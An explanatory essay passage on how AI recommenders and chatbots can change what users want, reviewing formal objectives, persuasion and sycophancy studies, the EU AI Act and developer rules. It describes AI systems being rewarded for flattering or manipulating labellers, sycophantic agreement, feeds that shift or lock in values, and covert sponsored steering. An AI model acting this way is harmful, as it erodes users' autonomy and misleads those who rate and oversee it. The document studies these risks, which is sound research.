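The last objective is a version of the agreement rule. A plan passes only if it is at least as good as having no system, judged by every set of values the user could come to hold. Among the plans that pass, the system picks one that can't be made better by some of those values without becoming worse by others. Carroll and colleagues note that this extends the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's proposal that people should approve of a nudge both before and after it. Sunstein and Thaler's test, "as judged by themselves", is closer to final reward if we apply it only after the nudge.

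Most of these objectives give Ben the calm feed, but only because he starts with calm tastes and would keep them without the system. If he joins after another platform has changed his values to 2 and 8, both a myopic system and one that maximises initial reward will show him provocative posts for as long as he stays.

The last objective also depends on what would happen without the system. Suppose the company takes its existing provocative feed as the baseline. By Ben's later values, each calm week is then 6 points worse for him than the baseline, so ParetoUD, though meant to protect him, rules out calm weeks and keeps him on the feed that changed him. Social media researchers have used several baselines, including posts in chronological order, random recommendations and no platform at all.

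Carroll and colleagues worked out what each objective would lead a system to do in five small invented examples. One, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, concerns a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. If his AI assistant motivates him to become one, he will hate it. A system that maximises initial reward pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, although he then rates his life at −10 in every period. Judging outcomes by his initial values does not preserve those values, because pursuing his ambition destroys it. Scoring by natural shifts gives the same result, since without the assistant he would have gone on wanting to be a poet.

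The two most cautious objectives, constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD, avoid this mistake, but in most of the examples they don't allow the system to do anything. That would be a poor result for a language tutor or a therapy chatbot, which people use partly because they want to change. ParetoUD could allow a music tutor that Ana wants both before and after her lessons, but not one that she would only later be glad to have had.

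Carroll and colleagues conclude that every objective they considered risks either unwanted influence or too much caution. Small examples can show that an objective can fail, but not how often it would fail in practice. Users in the model also cannot directly score a change in themselves. Ben might enjoy provocative posts and still object to becoming someone who needs them. Knight thought economists had overlooked this kind of preference.

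### What common training methods reward

Some recommender systems use reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over many visits. Each click reflects what the user wants at that moment, so their total is close to real-time reward. Such a system is rewarded for changing users' tastes if the new tastes produce more clicks. When Carroll and colleagues wrote, however, most recommenders in use optimised only one step ahead, which is closer to the myopic objective.

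Carroll and colleagues compare the usual way of training chatbots, in which labellers choose between answers, to final reward, because a labeller judges the whole answer from the state of mind she is in after reading it. She may therefore choose an answer because it flatters her, sounds authoritative or leaves out something she would have objected to. The training rewards the chatbot for influencing the labeller, and this affects users if the chatbot has learned to treat them the same way. If we count the whole answer as a single step, the same training looks myopic, so its resemblance to final reward depends partly on how we divide up time.

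Training on long conversations could have the opposite fault. Suppose developers learn what Charlie wants from a therapy chatbot, then train it to satisfy those preferences as fully as possible over months of simulated sessions. If he approved of unhealthy habits of thought at the start, the chatbot will encourage them even when he would otherwise have come to question them. This is lock-in, where a system keeps someone's preferences as they were when it learned them. Asking Charlie again every month may not help, because by then he may want what the chatbot has encouraged.

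These comparisons make simplifying assumptions, for example that a system can tell what state of mind each user is in. Without them, the score becomes an unplanned mixture of different people's values at different times. Carroll and colleagues expect that mixture to reward unwanted influence too, since nobody has chosen the weights with care. They describe what the training rewards, but finding out how far AI systems have actually changed people's preferences requires experiments on real users.

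### Looking less far ahead

Some researchers have proposed making systems short-sighted, so that they gain nothing from later changes in preferences. A system that plans one week ahead would show Ben the calm feed, which scores 5, rather than the provocative one, which scores 3. Over two weeks, the calm feed scores 10 and the provocative one 3 + 8 = 11, so a system that plans just two weeks ahead is already rewarded for changing his preferences.

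Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for real-time reward in a simple setting where a user's values can change only once. If the long-run average reward is higher after the change than the system could achieve without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change.

But some harmful influence increases the system's reward only in the short run. A misleading headline gets a click today and makes the reader trust the site less tomorrow. A system that plans only one step ahead will keep using such headlines, whereas one that plans further ahead may stop. This was among YouTube's reasons for exploring longer planning. No single planning horizon is therefore safe everywhere, since a short one suits cases where influence takes time to increase reward and a long one suits cases where users eventually notice the harm and react.

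### The same numbers, opposite judgments

Carroll and colleagues use two stories with identical numbers to give a reason to doubt that a ninth objective would succeed where the eight failed.

In the first story, Bob rates being left alone at 10 and being shown conspiracy theories at −100. If the system shows him them anyway, he comes to believe them, and then rates being left alone at −100 and seeing more at 100. In the second story, Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her sofa, rates being left alone at 10 and being nudged to exercise at −100. After a nudge gets her moving, she rates being left alone at −100 and further nudges at 100.

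Over three rounds, influencing either Diana or Bob earns a total real-time reward of −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, compared with 30 for not influencing them. Many people would accept influencing Diana but be appalled by influencing Bob. If those judgments are right, any formula that uses only these numbers must be wrong about one of them, because it has to treat the two cases alike.

Even if Armstrong and Mindermann's problem of inference were solved, the machine would still need a moral judgment about which changes to a person's values are acceptable, because this argument already assumes full information about every set of values the person could hold and what would cause each one.

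A critic could say that the numbers leave out an important difference between the two cases, because Bob has acquired false beliefs while Diana has only recovered some energy. A model that recorded this difference would help with Bob. Carroll and colleagues reply that designers can't record everything relevant, and that current methods for learning rewards mix preferences with beliefs, hunger and mood. Even complete information about Diana would not settle whether the system should respect her wish to be left alone.

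### Earlier technical remedies

Researchers had already proposed several of the eight objectives, or similar ones, as remedies. In 2021 Tom Everitt and colleagues suggested scoring a system's later actions by the person's initial values, so that the system would gain nothing directly by changing them. In 2022 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proposed ignoring any benefit the system gets through changes in the user's preferences. They scored outcomes by the preferences people would have had without the system.

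Both proposals remove a reason for a system to try to change people, but it may still change them as a side effect of actions it takes for other reasons. The poet's case shows how serious such a side effect can be.

Also in 2022, Carroll, Russell and two other researchers proposed estimating how far a recommender shifts users' preferences and penalising it for doing so. In simulations, they inferred preferences from users' histories and learned how those preferences changed. The penalty applies to shifts whether or not they are intended. But it discourages changes that people would welcome, such as coming to love jazz after a good recommendation, and it treats the preferences they would otherwise have had as the right ones.

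### Governing influence instead of avoiding it

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that influence on preferences is natural and unavoidable, so designers should govern it. They consider ParetoUD too cautious because doing nothing always passes its test. In their proposal, a system tries to raise a person's estimated well-being, which includes flourishing as well as satisfied preferences. The system must also respect limits on how it may change that person.

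They give five requirements. The system should avoid causing conflict between a person's short-term wants and deeper values. The person should endorse the outcome at the end. The system should not shift preferences too far or too fast compared with a baseline, and it should not make the person's factual beliefs less accurate. When it is unsure what the person wants, it should keep their options open.

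The limit on shifts is the easiest to apply to Ben. One provocative week moves his values from 5 and 3 to 2 and 8, a distance of 3 + 5 = 8 points. A cap of 2 points a week would rule this out, but a subtler feed could move him 2 points a week and reach the same values in four weeks. Kanwal and Tran therefore also limit the running total of his weekly distances from the baseline. The subtler feed's total is 2 + 4 + 6 + 8 = 20, so any limit below 20 would prevent the full shift.

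They do not say what the limits should be or how to measure the distance, and they acknowledge that these choices involve moral judgments. The baseline matters just as much. For an educational system, they suggest using a human tutor as the baseline, because a tutor is supposed to change pupils. They concede that using no intervention as the baseline works badly when people's existing preferences reflect discrimination or addiction. If Grace used a system measured against that baseline, a strict limit would protect the resignation that her village had taught her.

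The requirement of endorsement is weaker than it sounds, because Kanwal and Tran judge it by the preferences a person holds at the end. Ben's later values give the provocative feed 32 points, so he would probably endorse it. Final reward has the same weakness, and the other requirements have to make up for it. The rule about beliefs would protect Bob from conspiracy theories, but it would not protect Ben if provocative posts change his tastes without misinforming him.

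The system's designers choose all five requirements, much as a planner chooses what counts as a virtue. Kanwal and Tran call the requirements "meta-preferences", which wrongly suggests that they come from the user. A user could reasonably reject some of them. For example, someone who signs up for a demanding course may want it to change her quickly. Asking users which kinds of change they want would answer part of this objection, though their answers may change too. The proposal is so far a framework for research and includes no experiments showing that a system could follow it.

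### When an assistant remembers too well

The feed in the four-week example pulls Ben away from his earlier tastes. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) studies the opposite danger, that an AI system holds people to their earlier values. It simulates people who each have a personal AI assistant, which keeps a gradually updated record of its user's values and draws the user back towards it. Users also learn from experience, copy their neighbours and change their values at random, while the values that best suit their circumstances keep changing.

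If we leave out neighbours and random changes, and let circumstances change at a steady rate, the equations imply that a person eventually trails behind by

gap = v × (1 + α/λ) ÷ w,

where v is how fast circumstances change, w is how quickly the person learns from experience, α is the strength of the assistant's pull and λ is how quickly it updates its record. Suppose v is 1 point a year and w is 0.5. Without an assistant, the person is 2 points behind. With a pull of 0.3 and a slow update rate of 0.1, the gap grows to 8 points. An update rate of 0.6 reduces it to 3.

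People in the model trust an assistant that matches their present values, whether or not those values still suit their circumstances. A user can therefore remain satisfied while both the user and the assistant fail to adapt to changing circumstances. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that aligning an assistant with a fixed picture of someone's values risks locking those values in, and that more adaptive assistants may be safer.

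This follows from the model's assumptions, and nobody has measured how strong the pull is for real assistants. The model also treats distance from the prevailing conditions as a loss, so a dissenter in an unjust society scores badly. Tomašev and colleagues say that they make no moral claim here and that resisting social change can be a duty. Another limit is that the assistant pulls its user only towards the user's own past. Faster updating helps with that, but it would not help Ben, because a feed that quickly learned his new values would give him more of what had changed them.

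Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would give a general-purpose assistant standards of conduct instead of any of these objectives. The assistant could tell Ben that provocative feeds tend to change people's tastes and let him choose before his own have changed. But the standards would still have to cover conflicts between what a user wants at different times. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget this and order fast food. The assistant could agree with her in advance on a waiting period for cancelling the rule, which would protect her from a passing craving but leave her free to change her mind.

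## Do AI systems now in use change what people want, and what limits are set on them?

Training can reward an AI system for changing its users, but only studies of people can show whether systems now in use do so. In 2025 and 2026 researchers found that conversations with chatbots changed people's opinions, their judgements of their own behaviour and their stated choices. It is harder to tell whether anyone's wants changed, because most of the studies ended when the conversations did, and new beliefs could explain many of the changes.

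### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI systems with human persuaders in typed conversations about British policy. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and nobody told them whether their partner was human. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win up to £1,000. On average, the debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with a chat about a non-political topic. The AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

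Volume seems to explain much of the difference. An AI system replied almost at once with about 294 words, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI systems to human length and speed, the systems did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Conversations with more checkable claims also changed people's attitudes more, and inaccurate claims seemed to persuade about as well as accurate ones. The AI systems averaged 37 claims in favour of a policy, and someone who hears that many may support it because she now expects better results from it, without wanting different results.

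In another of their experiments, participants made a real choice with little money at stake, deciding how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and an AI system raised it by 21.3 pence.

Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI systems' effect on agreement had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the charity conversations, participants received another £1, and neither kind of persuader had a detectable effect on how much of it they donated. If the AI system had made people care more about the charity's work, they would probably have donated more the second time, though a small increase might not have been detectable.

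*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) reports a much smaller experiment that measured values directly. Americans wrote advice for people facing real dilemmas. Some first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had been instructed not to recommend anything, while the others read a fixed text written by AI. Immediately afterwards, those who had talked to a chatbot gave personal aims such as achievement 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations more weight, relative to social aims, than those who had read the text. By the next dilemma, which everyone tackled without a chatbot, the difference was close to zero. An assistant may therefore influence a decision while someone is making it, even if the person's values soon return to what they were.

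### Assistants that agree too much

Researchers call an assistant sycophantic if it flatters users or agrees with them too readily. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. They then asked participants to discuss a quarrel from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. On a seven-point scale, the sycophantic chatbot made participants about one point surer that they had been right and half a point less willing to repair the relationship. These participants also rated the chatbot's answers more highly and were more inclined to use it again.

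The experiment measured changes in moral judgement and intention but did not track whether anyone later apologised. A person who hears only support for her own side may still want to be fair to her friend, but conclude that she already has been.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, followed a representative American sample who talked with an AI every other day for three weeks. People generally preferred to take personal problems to friends and family. A sycophantic version of the AI narrowed that preference by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale, compared with a neutral version. Users of the sycophantic version were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70), although they spent no less time with other people.

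When 500 other people tried unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions, 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They mostly said it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. A developer who takes users' preferences as given has to count that choice in favour of the sycophantic version.

### The wish for an AI's company

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a chatbot or a human stranger, then assigned each person at random, whatever their answer, to a five-minute conversation with one or the other. Afterwards, 70.1 per cent of those assigned to the chatbot said they would choose AI next time, compared with 45.5 per cent of those assigned to a person. But people also came away with a much higher opinion of the support a chatbot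 can give, so the difference may reflect a change in their beliefs about chatbots rather than in their underlying desire for a sympathetic listener.

In a 28-day trial that Shi and colleagues ran with OpenAI, the share of participants who would choose a human to discuss personal matters with fell from 82.1 to 76.5 per cent. This happened only when the daily conversations were personal. Everyone used ChatGPT, so the trial compares topics of conversation and can't show what would have happened without a chatbot.

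*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring whether AI systems change what people want. The researchers adjusted a model's internal workings to strengthen or weaken its tendency to form a bond with the user, then had British adults talk to one version every weekday for four weeks. At first, people rated the warmer versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the colder ones, but by the twentieth conversation the gap was 4 points. Yet at the end of the month, users of the warmer versions expressed a wish for future AI companionship that was 5.8 points stronger. They were no healthier emotionally or socially than the other users.

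Psychologists distinguish liking an experience from wanting more of it, and here people's enjoyment fell while their desire for more did not. This makes a belief that AI is good company a weaker explanation for the result. Still, people were answering about a hypothetical future, during their last days of daily use. A separate group who had just one conversation showed no such effect a month later.

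Personalisation seems to have a limited effect. In the same trial, letting the model remember earlier conversations made little difference to most outcomes. *Tailored to you* (2026), a five-day Google DeepMind study of 992 people, also traced several changes mainly to repeated use, although personalisation did affect how people sought advice and shared information.

### Feeds

Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that showed randomly chosen users clips of celebrities urging them to go to bed. Late-night use rose by 14.75 per cent, and use remained higher for weeks after the campaign. Luo and colleagues conclude that the clips revealed an existing taste for celebrity videos to the system, which then recommended more of them. If so, the users' tastes stayed the same and only the system's information changed.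 Viewing records fit that account, but they can't rule out that the clips created some of the taste.

Influence can also last because people change which accounts they follow. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) describes a seven-week field experiment on X. Users who switched from a chronological feed to the platform's ranked feed moved towards more conservative opinions, while those who switched the other way showed no comparable change. People started following conservative activists while using the ranked feed and kept following them afterwards. The experiment measured political opinions, and found no effect on party loyalty or hostility between the parties.

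Designers can also use rankings to calm people down. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 users of Facebook, X and Reddit and reports that they reduced polarisation, which is again an attitude.

### Real conversations

Experiments pay people to talk to chatbots about set topics, so it helps to look at ordinary use too. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025 for their potential to distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe cases of each kind made up fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed at least moderate potential for distortion.

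The researchers also searched for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user regretting a message that Claude had written for her. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018 per cent, but none of distorted value judgements. Some of the researchers work for Anthropic, and the team used Claude to classify the conversations, although its ratings mostly agreed with human ones. A more basic problem is that someone whose values had shifted would judge the conversation by her new values and might not regret it.

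There is some evidence that people's preferences are stable. *PRISM-X* (2026) resurveyed people who had written in 2023 how they wanted AI to behave. Two years later, 92 per cent agreed that their statement still reflected their preferences, although the share using language models daily had risen from 5.3 to 32.3 per cent. But it is easy to agree with one's own words, and preferences about chatbots are only a small part of what people want.

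### What nobody has measured

| Study | Size | What it measured | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | 6,923 people | Attitudes and small donations | 5–10 months later for attitudes, about 4.5 for donations |
| Rahman and colleagues | 200 people | Stated values | The next task |
| Cheng and colleagues | 1,604 people | Moral judgements and intentions | Straight afterwards |
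| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 people | Stated inclination to seek advice | End of three weeks' use |
| Shi and colleagues | 981 people in the long trial | Stated choice of listener | End of 28 days' use |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 people | Liking, attachment and stated wishes | End of four weeks' use |
| Sharma and colleagues | 1.5 million conversations | Signs of distortion in the text | None after the conversation |

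None of these studies measured a lasting change in preferences. To measure one, researchers would have to randomly assign people to use an assistant for some months, take it away, and wait before testing them in a new setting. The test should be a choice that requires people to give something up, and everyone should have the same facts. To study companionship, researchers might wait a year and then let each person choose between an hour with a chatbot and an hour with a friend. It is reasonable to suspect that today's assistants change what people want, but no one has yet run such a trial.

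### The European Union's ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned certain manipulative AI systems since February 2025. The ban applies only if several conditions are all met, and we can check them against the provocative feed that changed Ben's tastes.

| Condition | Ben's feed |
|---|---|
| The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Doubtful, because he can see every post |
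| Its aim or effect is to distort his behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing his ability to make an informed decision | Doubtful, because he knows what he is opening |
| He therefore takes a decision he would not otherwise have taken | Probably, because he returns for more |
| This causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to him or to others | Only if the anger damages his health, his finances or someone else |

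A company can break the rule without intending to, because the rule covers a system's effects as well as its purpose. The Act's preamble counts harm that builds up over time, but it exempts lawful psychological treatment and does not treat common, legitimate advertising practices as manipulation in themselves. A separate clause bans systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation in ways likely to cause significant harm. Fines can reach 35 million euros or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

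The Act protects people's decisions but leaves a gap in protecting their preferences. Suppose the feed has already changed Ben's tastes. When he opens the app tomorrow, he will be well informed and will get what he wants. A court could ask whether the feed impaired his decisions while it was changing his tastes, but none of the article's conditions concerns whether anyone was entitled to change them.

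### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

The developers' own rules go further. In its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI forbids the assistant from steering users towards an agenda of its own, whether by psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts or selective emphasis. The assistant also must not be sycophantic or pursue revenue for OpenAI as a goal. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section on respecting users' ties with other people, to discourage isolation and emotional reliance on the assistant.

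In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to change people's minds only by legitimate means, such as sharing evidence and giving good arguments, and to appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. If Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, Anthropic takes that as a sign that something has gone wrong. Anthropic accepts dependence that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Anthropic wants Claude to provide it and also help the person find support elsewhere.

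These rules bind only the companies that wrote them, and the companies can change them. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with at least moderate potential for distortion. A company that trains on such ratings may undo part of what its rules are meant to achieve.

Both companies assume that influence is legitimate when it works through a person's reasoning, is open, and is something she would approve of. The persuasion experiments give reason to question the first condition. An AI system that sends Ana 37 true claims in 15 minutes gives her evidence and hides nothing, but she can't check or weigh that many in the time. A rule about honest methods would also need to cover the number of claims and how fast they arrive.

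### Quitting gambling, and learning to love wine

Suppose Ben has lost 4,000 euros on football bets and asks an assistant to help him stop wanting to bet. The assistant reminds him of his losses every Friday, helps him plan Saturdays with friends and talks him through his cravings. This is preference shaping, but it breaks none of these rules, because Ben chose the goal, he knows the methods, and the assistant is reducing harm.

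His request has limits, though. If the assistant invented a debt to frighten him, or taught him to rely on it instead of his friends, it would be using methods he never agreed to. If he asks for the odds on Saturday night, the assistant can hold him to a waiting period he agreed to, as with Alice's fast food, but it should not refuse him permanently.

Kanwal and Tran point out that health services already treat addictive wants as a proper target for intervention. That would support helping Ben even if he had not asked. His request is a much safer basis, because a company allowed to act on its own diagnosis can call any want it finds inconvenient an addiction.

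Suppose Ana asks an assistant only for recipes, and it adds a true remark about wine to each one. A year later she loves wine, spends 60 euros a month on it and is glad to have discovered it. Article 5 almost certainly doesn't apply, since nobody deceived her and the harm is small. If a wine merchant secretly pays for the remarks, the assistant fails Anthropic's test of disclosure and steers her in the way that OpenAI forbids.

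The case is harder if no hidden sponsor is paying for the mentions of wine. The system may mention wine because, in training, users who took it up gave the recipes higher ratings. It then makes no false statement, and Ana approves of the result. But her approval is weak evidence that the influence was acceptable, because it comes from the taste that the system gave her. The disclosure test doesn't help much either, because each remark is harmless and the developers may not know about the pattern, which appears only when someone compares thousands of conversations.

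A friend who loves wine might have had the same effect on Ana. But she could have seen the friend's enthusiasm and allowed for it, and the friend would not have been influencing millions of other people in the same way. The assistant could be more like the friend if it asked Ana at the start whether she wanted suggestions outside her usual tastes, and told her when it was making one. She could agree to that without knowing where it would lead. Developers would also have to search their systems for tastes they were spreading by accident.

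### Is it possible to forbid all influence?

Kanwal and Tran argue that no design is neutral, because every design makes some actions easier and others harder. In an experiment by Rahman and colleagues, even chatbots told not to recommend anything changed people's priorities for a while, which supports this argument. A rule against all influence would forbid an assistant from answering questions.

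The rules in force cover only certain methods, aims and harms, and leave ordinary advice alone. Some influence is unavoidable, but that doesn't excuse a company for choosing more of it, just as it doesn't excuse a government. The experiments support this reply by showing that versions of the same assistant differ measurably in how they affect people. A developer can't release a version with no effect, but it can test several and reject one that makes users want more time with the assistant without doing them any good.

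Such tests show only how the versions differ from each other. To find out how much the mildest version changes people, researchers need a comparison group that uses no AI, as Ibrahim and colleagues had for three weeks. People who have never used a language model are becoming scarce. Their share of the participants in *PRISM-X* fell from 19.4 per cent in 2023 to 2.1 per cent in 2025.
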